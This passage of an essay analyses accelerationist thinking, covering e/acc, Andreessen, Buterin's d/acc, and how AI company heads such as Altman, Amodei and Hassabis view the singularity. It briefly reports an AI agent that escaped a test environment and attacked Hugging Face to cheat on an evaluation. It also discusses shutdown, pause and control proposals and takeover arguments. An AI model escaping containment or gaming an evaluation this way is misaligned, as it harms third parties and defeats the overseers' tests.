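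*p*₁/*p*₂ = (*r*₁/*r*₂) × e^(*S*₁ − *S*₂),

where *p* is the chance of reaching an outcome, *r* is the chance of its running backwards to the start, and *S* is the entropy released along the way.

Verdon and bayeslord say that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that turn more energy into entropy. This claim accounts for the last factor in the equation but ignores *r*₁/*r*₂. If one outcome releases 10 more units of entropy than another, the last factor alone makes it about 22,000 times more likely. But if that outcome is also 22,000 times less likely to run backwards, the two factors cancel, and both outcomes are equally probable. For anything as complicated as a living cell, nobody can calculate the chance of reversal, so the theory can't predict which outcome is more likely.

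England acknowledged this in a 2015 paper, which a reader quotes in a comment on the LessWrong article. He warned that matter can absorb energy and then lose the ability to absorb more, and that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". He concluded that we can't generally assume that dissipation will keep increasing.

The theory also covers only systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive energy from outside, such as a pond in sunlight. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole is not such a system. If entropy did set the direction of cosmic history, life would hardly matter, because black holes produce so much more entropy. When two black holes of three solar masses each merge, they create more entropy than a civilisation using all the starlight in the Milky Way could produce in many times the present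 age of the universe. If that civilisation diverted one of the black holes to save an inhabited planet, preventing the merger, it would permanently reduce the universe's entropy production.

Even on Earth, dissipating energy is different from being intelligent. A forest fire turns the energy stored in trees into heat within hours, and a dark solar panel wired to a heater may dissipate more sunlight than a tree does. The notes obscure this difference by changing the goal halfway through, from matter that converts energy into entropy to civilisations that convert it into "utility". People do need energy for almost everything they value, but they can also waste it, and the physics doesn't distinguish useful consumption from waste.

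### Markets and variety

The economic half of the argument does not depend on the physics. Friedrich Hayek had argued decades earlier that prices gather knowledge no planner could collect, because it is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Markets solve problems that nobody in them understands as a whole, and it is reasonable to call this a kind of intelligence. The notes mention that Land also thought of capitalism this way. They do not mention Kurzweil, and they call the end point of the process the "technocapital singularity", which is Land's phrase.

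An intelligence can be good at pursuing the wrong goal, as Bostrom argued about machines. Markets supply what people with money will pay for, without accounting for harm to anyone outside the transaction. The founders assume that what is profitable is also useful to civilisation as a whole, which is often true, but a company can also make money from a factory that poisons a river.

Their argument for variety rests on a theorem that the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest version, a population consists of several types, and each type grows at its own fixed rate, called its fitness. Types that are fitter than average become a larger share of the population, so average fitness rises. It rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, a measure of how far the types differ from the average. If half the population has a fitness of 1 and the other half 3,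 the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average starts rising by 1 per unit of time. If every type has a fitness of 2, the variance is 0 and the average stays at 2.

The simple version assumes that one type's success does not change conditions for the others. Suppose clean factories earn 10 each when nobody pollutes. Polluting saves a factory 2, but if all of them pollute, the damage costs each one 6. A polluter always earns 2 more than a clean rival in the same conditions, so polluters take over, and average earnings fall from 10 to 6. There was variety throughout and selection worked as the theorem says, but every factory ended up poorer because the spread of polluters worsened conditions for all of them.

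Selection also improves a population by eliminating failures. That is acceptable when one of thousands of start-ups goes bankrupt, but if an experiment with AI destroyed human civilisation, no better-adapted rival would be left to replace it. The founders could reply that this is a reason to have many independent societies, and they like the idea of "network states", online communities that would compete for members and money. But these societies would still share a planet, so an AI built by one could endanger them all.

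Their case against central control is stronger. Regulators work with simple models of a society too complicated for anyone to predict, and they receive information that loses accuracy as it moves up a hierarchy. If the people at the top become corrupt, everyone below suffers. These are good reasons to doubt that a government could plan the course of AI in detail, but weaker reasons to oppose every rule, because a rule can work without a model of the whole economy. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, gives asbestos and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, as examples of technologies that people gave up or restricted. He thinks humanity is quite good at this, even when the industries are very profitable.

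### The will of the universe

The notes finally move from describing the world to prescribing action, saying that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by working towards larger and more intelligent civilisations. But a natural tendency doesn't establish what people should do. The LessWrong article points out that high infant mortality was also a strong natural tendency, and people were right to fight it. People fall whether or not they choose to obey gravity. If they have to campaign for larger and more intelligent civilisations, the universe can't favour those civilisations very strongly.

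A defender of e/acc might say that values evolve as well, so cultures that value growth will eventually outnumber those that do not. Perhaps they will, but the spread of a value does not show that it is good. The founders could instead argue, without appealing to the universe, that growth makes people healthier and freer. That would be a respectable case, but it would depend on how growth affects people, and anyone could then ask whether a particular technology has those effects.

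The founders cannot easily fall back on that position, because they do not put people at the centre. Their notes state that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", unlike transhumanism, which they call "anthropocentric". They expect people to one day see transhumanism as we now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Verdon counts himself among the "post-humanists", who think intelligence must move into other materials before it can spread to the stars.

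Kurzweil's future also leaves biology behind, but he insists on calling the result human. Verdon and bayeslord don't require that continuity, so they can see success in a future that many transhumanists would regard as the death of everyone they know. They do care whether the successors are conscious. They argue in their notes that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, machines that think but feel nothing, because these would lose out to conscious ones, but they give no evidence that feeling is an advantage. If it is not, the process they want to speed up could produce a universe full of activity that nobody experiences.

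Many people who put "e/acc" after their names probably never accepted all this. The New Atlantis reports that both founders have repeatedly supported work on making AI serve human welfare, which bayeslord calls "reliability engineering". They object to letting fear guide the technology. In an informal poll, supporters split about evenly between left and right. For most supporters, the label may have meant little more than enthusiasm for building things, which doesn't require accepting England's or Fisher's ideas.

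### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the best-known statement of this enthusiasm, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He says populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going forever. He thinks free markets are the best way to develop technology, for the reasons Hayek gave. He calls markets and technology together the "techno-capital machine", a term he credits to Land.

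Andreessen then cites Kurzweil's law by name, quoting its claim that technological advances "tend to feed on themselves, increasing the rate of further advance". He also documents the debt by listing Kurzweil among more than fifty "patron saints" of techno-optimism, along with Land, Kevin Kelly, Hayek, John von Neumann and the two founders of e/acc. Kurzweil's law is only one step in the argument. Andreessen takes his economics from the free-market tradition, and does not mention the six epochs or a date for the singularity.

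He also turns the law into a goal, because he defines accelerationism as a deliberate effort to push technology forward so that Kurzweil's law comes true. But a law of nature would hold without deliberate effort, which would make the manifesto unnecessary. If progress does need defenders, it could also slow down or stop.

Andreessen's position is most defensible if the law of accelerating returns is read as conditional, so that technology builds on its own results wherever people let it. Kurzweil's account also leaves room for human effort, because investors and engineers are part of the feedback loop. But Kurzweil thought that no firm or country could risk holding back, and Andreessen plainly thinks they can hold back. He complains that fear of nuclear technology stopped a US plan to have 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future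 is "open, not predetermined". So Andreessen has dropped Kurzweil's assumption that nobody can stop the process and kept the exponential curve as a goal. E/acc has the same difficulty. *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, reports that the movement's manifesto says the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", yet the movement exists to oppose people who might slow it down.

If people can slow technology down, they are responsible for the consequences when they do. Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, are "a form of murder". He has a serious point, because AI could help prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, and deaths caused by delay matter as much as any others. Peter Singer similarly argues that a passer-by should rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond. But the passer-by can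 see the child and knows the rescue is safe, whereas people who want to slow AI down think that building it may kill everyone.

Andreessen also counts only the deaths that delay would cause. By the same rule, anyone who speeds up an AI that kills people is guilty of the deaths that caution would have prevented. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million deaths. There are more than 8 billion people alive, so a year's delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by just under a tenth of a percentage point. The two sides disagree about whether delay would do that, and calling delay "murder" doesn't resolve the disagreement. Bostrom's 2026 models include the risk of extinction. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names for what he describes as a sixty-year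 campaign of demoralisation against technology.

Andreessen can leave out the risk because he is certain that machines will remain tools. The techno-capital machine "works for us", he writes, and people "will always be the masters of technology". Land, his favourite philosopher and the source of the machine's name, wrote that mankind was its host, not its master. Andreessen gives no argument against this. He mainly extrapolates from earlier machines, such as the train and the microchip, which did serve people on the whole. But none of them could make plans, and the argument for alarm concerns machines that can. He admits that people lose some choice as machines make decisions for them, but he thinks the freedom that comes with wealth more than makes up for it.

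His claim about jobs has a similar gap. He argues from David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage that people will always find work, however good machines become. Even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because their own time is limited. That is true and may well keep people employed, but it does not guarantee a decent wage. If a machine can do a person's daily work for a dollar, no employer will pay a person much more than a dollar to do it.

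The manifesto's best evidence about who gains from technology is the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create and everyone else receives the rest. This counts strongly against the view that technology mainly enriches its owners, but it is an average over past innovations and can't show that the next one will be safe. Nordhaus, another of the manifesto's patron saints, is best known for arguing that governments should tax carbon emissions, because the market doesn't charge polluters for the damage they do.

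Andreessen wants growth for different reasons than the founders of e/acc. He thinks people are the ultimate resource and would like there to be 50 billion of them or more, on Earth and eventually on other planets. He says he is not a utopian and takes people as they are. Like Peter Thiel, he thinks stagnation is the enemy. A reader who shares these hopes can still ask which technologies would help fulfill them and which would put them at risk.

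### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, asked that question a month later. His essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen, accepts much of the optimists' case. He thinks that technology has brought enormous benefits and that even a decade of delay does great harm. He notes that past warnings about overpopulation were wrong and led to forced sterilisations in India. But he does not think that maximising profit will automatically produce the right technologies, and writes in a passage Nielsen quotes that "not just magnitude but also direction matters".

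Buterin treats AI as an exception because he regards it as a new kind of mind, which might replace humans as the most powerful species. He takes seriously the possibility that it could kill everyone, though he says people should be wary of any speculative story with many steps. He also worries that people could survive but lose control. He compares a person commanding a superintelligence to an eight-year-old who legally owns an adult. The adult could probably persuade the child to sign a release. He also argues that civilisations that let machines take charge would outcompete those that insisted on human control, so people might end up as pets even if nobody intended it.

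Nielsen thinks this is plausible but too simple. Chess is very competitive and computers play it far better than people, yet people still run the world championship. The example is only partly reassuring, because the championship excludes computers and no such rule protects human managers or generals from competition from computers.

Buterin fears concentrated human power almost as much. He wrote that OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and that similar tools might let an elite of 500 people, or a board of five, control a whole country. Dictators have always needed soldiers willing to obey, but a dictator with an army of robots could invade a neighbour within hours of getting angry. Buterin therefore distrusts plans to make AI safe by handing it to a small group, which is how he sees many of the safety movement's proposals.

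He calls his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Differential means that people should speed up some technologies more than others. He wants to accelerate those that make it easier to protect people rather than attack them, preferably in forms that don't depend on a central authority. His model is Switzerland, which is hard to invade because of its mountains but easy for its neighbours to trade with. He thinks this helped the Swiss remain free. If defence were easy everywhere, people would be safer and have less need for powerful rulers to protect them.

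In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) listed progress on open-source vaccines, growing attention to clean indoor air, and new uses of cryptography that let people prove facts about themselves without revealing their identity. He also praised prediction markets and Community Notes, a system in which users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts. A real strength of his programme is that all of these would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless, so people can support it without relying entirely on a forecast.

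Buterin's approach asks people to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones, and often they can't. People who learn the biology needed to produce a vaccine quickly also learn how viruses work, and an AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Much depends on who gets a technology and when, so a list of good inventions should come with a policy for sharing them. Nielsen adds that Buterin doesn't say how to change the market so that it funds the right things. Safety tends to be a public good, which benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, so private investors supply too little of it.

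Defence usually improves after an attack, too. People cleaned up smog and repaired the ozone layer after living with the damage for years. As with Kurzweil's example of computer viruses, this doesn't work if people can't recover from the first disaster. Buterin had accepted this by 2025. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his warning that "it's not clear that the default outcome is automatically positive" when superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years. He concluded that speeding up beneficial development was no longer enough and that people also had to be able to slow down anything harmful.

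ChainCatcher (2025) summarises his two proposals. The first would make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it causes, which would give them a reason to be careful without requiring a regulator to approve each model. The second would equip industrial AI hardware with a "soft pause" mechanism that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent in an emergency.

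The second proposal is hard to reconcile with decentralisation, because somebody would have to decide when to pause, and that power would be one of the greatest anyone had ever held. Buterin had already met a smaller version of this problem when he advised a scheme in which Ethereum users jointly fund public projects. He suggested letting users pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority are much better at rewarding what they like than at agreeing on what to stop, which is why even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a board.

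Like Buterin, Kurzweil wanted defensive technologies and limits on particular dangerous designs, and Buterin is closer to him than Land is. But Buterin, though an optimist, rejects the assumption that things will go well by default. He believes in rapid progress and dislikes central control, yet still wants a way to slow development.

### Standing in 2025 and 2026

Land, the least hopeful of these writers, has attracted the most new attention. In October 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and a guest spent nearly half an hour on his ideas about AI, and Spike Art Magazine described him as "suddenly everywhere", including in the *Financial Times*. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a reprint of a *New Yorker* article, describes his first public appearance in the United States since 2016. David Holz, the founder of the image-generating company Midjourney,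 hosted about a hundred people at a mansion in San Francisco. Land shared the stage with Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with states run like companies. Land named this anti-democratic movement the Dark Enlightenment in 2012.

Many of the guests who gathered around Land afterwards said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that some employees are curious about him, but not that they agree with him. The reporter did not find their questions particularly right-wing. They asked what the point of politics or having children would be if humanity was doomed. The musician Grimes said she felt an urge to make it all stop and "see beauty more". Land predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe was more beautiful.

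Andreessen has had more direct access to government. In October 2025 Sobchak called him an official adviser to the White House, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at his firm, became the administration's senior policy adviser on AI. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. The following month Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Vance's remark is close to the manifesto in tone, and the personal links make some influence likely.

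But the same policy had other support. Trump's party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, and the government wanted to stay ahead of China. By 2025 building AI infrastructure accounted for almost 40 per cent of American economic growth, according to the *New Yorker* article, so any administration would have hesitated to slow it down. Investors such as Andreessen also stood to profit from light regulation, whatever they believed about the future. His beliefs may have strengthened the case for a policy that he and the administration already had other reasons to want. The link from e/acc's thermodynamics to any decision in Washington is much weaker, because the pursuit of growth and national power could have led politicians to the same choices without it.

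## What the heads of the AI companies say

The people who run the leading AI companies have described their expectations for AI in essays, interviews and a book. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. All five have a stake in the subject. A chief executive who says superintelligence is close may be trying to raise money, hire researchers or influence a law, and may also believe it. Their statements are therefore better evidence of what they will defend in public than of what they think in private.

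None of the company heads accepts all six of Kurzweil's assumptions. They all build on the idea that intelligence is computation and reject the idea that things will go well by default. They differ most over whether people should merge with machines and whether anyone can stop the process, a question on which Altman has changed his mind.

### Altman's merge

In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman published two blog posts on why people should fear machine intelligence and what they should do about it. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, a post that reprints them, recommends them as some of the clearest explanations of the danger by anyone at an AGI company. Altman told readers to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so his public writing on AI began with the safety movement's arguments rather than Kurzweil's.

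Two years later, in *The Merge* (2017), Altman sounded much more like Kurzweil. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. They used to call this the singularity, but many now avoided the word because the prospect felt uncomfortably real. He thought the word also wrongly suggested a single moment, because he saw the merge as gradual. He believed it had already begun, since phones directed what people did and social media determined how they felt.

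Kurzweil's merger takes place inside the brain. Altman thought people might plug in electrodes, but might also just become "really close friends with a chatbot". He wanted a merger because he expected conflict between two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, and he hoped to put them on one team. A chatbot friend does not obviously achieve that, because it would remain a separate being whose interests could still diverge from ours.

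Altman thought that if the merge failed, humanity might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk had used the same image on Twitter in 2014, a year before he and Altman founded OpenAI together, so Altman may have got it from him.

Altman also wrote that hardware was improving exponentially, that the number of people working on AI was growing exponentially, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". But multiplying two exponentials only gives a faster exponential. If hardware and the number of researchers each double every two years, their product doubles every year. Growth is double exponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, which would happen if the extra researchers made hardware improve ever faster. Kurzweil's equations include that link.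 Altman cited the same two trends and used the same phrase, which suggests that he got the idea from Kurzweil or from people who had read him, but he did not name a source.

In 2017 he thought the process "probably cannot be stopped", because science eventually does whatever physics allows. That argument gives no timescale, and a fifty-year ban would matter a great deal to people alive today. He ended the post by calling for worldwide coordination, so he evidently thought people could still influence the result.

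By March 2021 Altman had turned from the merging of humans and machines to economics. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, he called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and said that smart machines would help to make smarter ones. He expected the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero, and imagined housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate a $300,000 house would cost about $290 after twenty years, though his own housing example assumes that the buyer already owns the land. He proposed taxing land and companies, because he expected them to hold most of the wealth, and warned that without new policies most people would end up worse off. Kurzweil had treated the distribution of wealth as a minor problem that falling prices would solve.

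Altman also predicted in the essay that within five years computers would read legal documents and give medical advice, and they now do. He expected them to do assembly-line work next and thought scientific discoveries were decades away. In December 2026 he said that existing models were "obviously capable of net new discovery", so this came much sooner than he had expected.

### A gentle singularity

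In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) gave his own version of accelerating returns. He claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence, spending has to grow exponentially for intelligence to rise at a steady rate. He also claimed that the economic value of intelligence is "super-exponential". If each added unit multiplies value by more than the one before, value will eventually grow faster than the tenfold increases in cost, and he saw no reason for the exponential growth in investment to stop.

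Altman's other observation was that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Under Moore's law, by comparison, computing power doubles every eighteen months, or grows about 1.6 times a year. As evidence, he cited a 150-fold fall in the price per unit of text between early 2023 and mid-2024. He gave no data for the claim about value, though the case for ever larger investment depends on it. OpenAI needs that investment, which is a reason to want better evidence, but not to think that Altman doubts the claim.

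In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He added that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. In his account, new abilities seem astonishing at first, then become routine and are soon expected. He wrote that people are climbing an exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve".

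Altman's essay combines all three meanings of "singularity" that Yudkowsky separated in 2007. The event horizon comes from Vinge, "takeoff" is the safety movement's usual word for the start of an intelligence explosion, and the smooth curve is Kurzweil's. These meanings do not fit together well. An exponential curve looks the same from every point, so it has no event horizon to pass. And on Vinge's account, someone who had passed the event horizon could not say much about the 2030s. The essay makes more sense if Altman only meant that companies had found a method that works and would keep using it.

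Altman differs from Kurzweil mainly on how people will fare. Kurzweil expected unenhanced people to fall behind. Altman thinks they can adapt to almost anything, citing the new jobs that followed the industrial revolution. But that adjustment took generations, and he imagines AI doing ten years of research in a month. By October 2026 he no longer found the comparison reassuring. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, a podcast transcript, he said the field had not explained well why the possible harms were worth it. He said people heard talk of another industrial revolution and thought that perhaps the last one "wasn't that good and this one sounds worse".

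Altman has been inconsistent about when the singularity begins. In 2025 he said we had already passed the event horizon. The Decoder reports that in a post for OpenAI's tenth anniversary he expected the company to build superintelligence within the next ten years, while daily life stayed much the same. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he told a podcaster that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In December he told another that we were on the eve of it. These were mostly casual remarks, but they show that he uses the word for a general sense of speed and not for an event that anyone could date. Kurzweil, by contrast, predicts the singularity for 2045, which is specific enough to be proved wrong.

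The July remark came days after an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at a consulting firm, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. That is a fair answer to Altman's claim, but it should not reassure anyone who accepts the argument for instrumental convergence, because the machine in Yudkowsky's example that turns the solar system into computers to prove a theorem is also pursuing a task that people set.

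### Altman asks for limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which contradicts Altman's earlier view that nobody can stop the process. They wrote that OpenAI wants people to keep control, and that this is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up that control.

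*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the plan. AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

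The companies can use perplexity to compare models with one another, but it is an odd way to compare models with people. Even language models that were far worse than people at nearly everything else have beaten them at guessing the next word. A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability would therefore need a second test that relates perplexity scores to the things people care about. Altman and Brockman partly accept this, since they say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

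Altman explained the change a week later on a podcast run by Andreessen's venture capital firm. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called himself a natural-born accelerationist and said he had regretfully concluded that a cap was needed. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, would go well for people. According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly well, and people in 2020 could still roughly foresee 2025, but he could not now confidently predict 2029. This is close to Vinge's original idea, and it takes the loss of foresight seriously, which the 2025 essay did not.

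Altman also said the industry had seemed to offer people wealth in exchange for their freedom and their say in the future, as if they would be happy pets. He thought this was the wrong direction as well as bad public relations. Kurzweil had Molly raise the same worry in his 2005 dialogue. He answered that preserving people would require very little from the machines, whereas Altman's objection is that being looked after is not enough.

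But Altman hasn't given up on the merge. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying that the cap need not be "a forever limit because I think people will get smarter". The cap limits how much more capable than people machines may be, so it would rise as people improved. He may have meant only that people will learn to work with better tools, but he has also backed Merge Labs, a brain-implant company. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* describes it as a direct rival to Musk's Neuralink, valued at $850 million before it had fully launched.

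### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei deliberately avoids the style of singularity writing. He complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also dislikes the "sci-fi" tone of much writing about radical futures, with its uploaded minds and space travel, because it carries unstated assumptions about what future people should want. Uploaded minds and the spread of intelligence through space are central to Kurzweil's last two epochs, though Amodei doesn't name him there.

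Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The idea resembles Kurzweil's thousand fast-thinking scientists, for whom a year would be like a millennium, but Amodei also considers what they would have to wait for.

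Amodei rejects the idea that such a country would transform the world within days, which he calls "the Singularity". Borrowing from economics, he argues that more intelligence may gain a laboratory little if it lacks something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Cells grow at their own speed, and physicists can't choose between theories without data from a particle accelerator. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow progress, and physics sets absolute limits. Over time, intelligence can find ways around many of these obstacles, for example by inventing an experiment that doesn't need live animals.

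In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), Amodei predicts that AI will compress the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more brilliant researchers.

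If a project spends half its time waiting for cells, animals or patients, doing all the thinking instantly would only halve its length. To finish ten times faster, it can spend no more than a tenth of its original time waiting. Amodei answers that most discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue hundreds of them at once. This is a good answer for laboratory techniques but a weaker one for the treatments that come from them. Sanders mentions rentosertib, a lung drug that a company created with generative AI. In September 2026 the company gave it to the first patient in a trial that it expects to enrol 320 people over 52 weeks, and better drug design would not shorten that period.

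For the near future, Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in five to ten years is about as fast as Kurzweil's or faster, though it sounds much more cautious. Kurzweil claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which would give the 2030s about 115 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Amodei expects his pace only in certain fields and only once powerful AI exists, and he does not continue the curve to a thousandfold increase by 2100.

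Amodei also shares some of Kurzweil's hopes. He thinks AI could extend human lifespan and improve people's ordinary mental abilities, which are transhumanist goals even if he avoids the word. But he expects medicine to achieve them, without people having to merge with machines. He thinks market forces make the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, whereas the risks depend on what people do, so he and Anthropic have talked more about the risks than the benefits.

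He returned to those risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He worried about AI systems that act against their makers, governments or companies that use AI to seize power, and the loss of jobs. He also shared Bill Joy's fear that a single person could cause mass destruction, but he thought Joy's remedy of giving up the research could not work for AI. If one company stopped, others would carry on, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. This is Vinge's argument from competition, applied to AI companies and authoritarian states. But he did think people could slow the technology down, and by November he was delaying the training of Anthropic's next model.

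### Hassabis in the foothills

Hassabis told Google's developer conference in May 2026 that humanity stood in the foothills of the singularity, but he has said less about a singularity than that phrase suggests. He admitted to Axios that he used some terms that were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He forecast AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, and could have believed this even if he exaggerated to get attention. He described the coming year of AI agents as a practice run.

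At Stanford the following month, he predicted that in ten years people will look back on the present and realise they were in the foothills. He also expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, the change brought by AGI would take about a decade. He offers this as a comparison, not a law, and does not support it with a long exponential curve or with evolution.

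His confidence has a better basis in AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It gives him a stronger reason than most people have to think that AI can greatly speed up science. He told the Stanford audience, in remarks published by McDowell, that biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures in fifty years of experiments. AlphaFold predicted 200 million, each in seconds. At the biologists' average pace of 3,000 a year, that would have taken nearly 67,000 years.

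The same example also supports Amodei's list of limits. AlphaFold learned from the 150,000 structures, so it needed those fifty years of experiments. Its task also had a clear goal, which many scientific problems lack. And predicting a structure is only an early step towards a drug. The figure of 67,000 years therefore applies to one task that suited AI unusually well.

Hassabis is closest to Kurzweil in his interest in the brain. Kurzweil hoped to copy its design, and Hassabis studied neuroscience partly to find ideas for algorithms. But Hassabis calls AI the ultimate tool for science rather than the next stage of human beings, and at Stanford he did not assume a good outcome. He fears a "race to the bottom" between companies and wants regulation quick enough to keep up.

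### Musk's implants and Suleyman's containment

Musk warned about AI years before he ran an AI company. In 2014 he compared building it to summoning a demon, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He founded xAI the same year because he did not think others would stop and preferred to take part. He had helped found OpenAI for the same reason.

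Musk also started Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. His argument for merging with machines is mostly about speed. People take in a lot of information through their eyes but respond slowly, by talking or typing with their thumbs. He argues that a direct connection to a computer would let them keep up with AI and perhaps share its aims. Musk sees the merger as a defence against being left behind, rather than as the reward at the end of progress that Kurzweil describes.

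Faster communication would not by itself keep a person in charge. If the machine does nearly all the thinking, the person may end up approving conclusions they can't check. Implants also require surgery and years of medical trials, while new AI models appear every few months, so Musk's defence is likely to arrive after the AI it is meant to guard against.

Musk uses the word "singularity" freely. In a January newsletter article, *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, prinz (2026) notes that Musk had recently declared that we had entered the singularity. In July, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent advances, including the attack on Hugging Face. He didn't define the word either time, so these statements are better evidence of his mood than of his theory.

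In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, Suleyman treats arguments about when superintelligence will arrive as a distraction from much closer problems, and focuses on how new technologies spread. He argues that once people find a general-purpose technology useful, it gets cheaper and reaches almost everyone, and that hardly any society has prevented this. He expects AI and engineered biology to spread in the same way, giving small groups the power to do great harm.

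He agrees with Kurzweil that such technologies are extremely hard to stop, but he concludes that people have to contain them anyway. Failure could mean catastrophe, and controls strict enough to prevent one could require a surveillance state, so he looks for a narrow path between the two. In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil was much more confident that limited controls would be enough.

At Microsoft, Suleyman now leads work on what he calls "humanist superintelligence". The company's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The agent that attacked Hugging Face worked around the rules rather than fail at its task, so the draft addresses a real problem. But Microsoft had not yet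 used the draft in training, and writing down priorities does not solve the alignment problem, which is how to make sure a model follows them.

### The research loop

The table compares the five leaders with Kurzweil. "Not used" means that a leader's argument in the texts and statements above does not include the idea, though the leader may still believe it.

| Kurzweil's assumption | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis | Musk | Suleyman |
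|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is at least exponential | Kept | Altered: very fast, with limits | Altered: very fast, no fixed curve | Not used | Altered: waves that spread as costs fall |
| Intelligence is computation | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Technology continues evolution | Kept in 2017, then rarely used | Not used | Not used | Kept as a fear | Not used |
| Nobody can stop it | Kept until 2021, dropped by 2026 | Altered: people can slow it | Not used | Altered: wanted a pause, then joined in | Altered: very hard, but necessary |
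| Good by default | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| People merge with machines | Altered: gradual and partly social | Dropped | Not used | Kept as a defence | Dropped |

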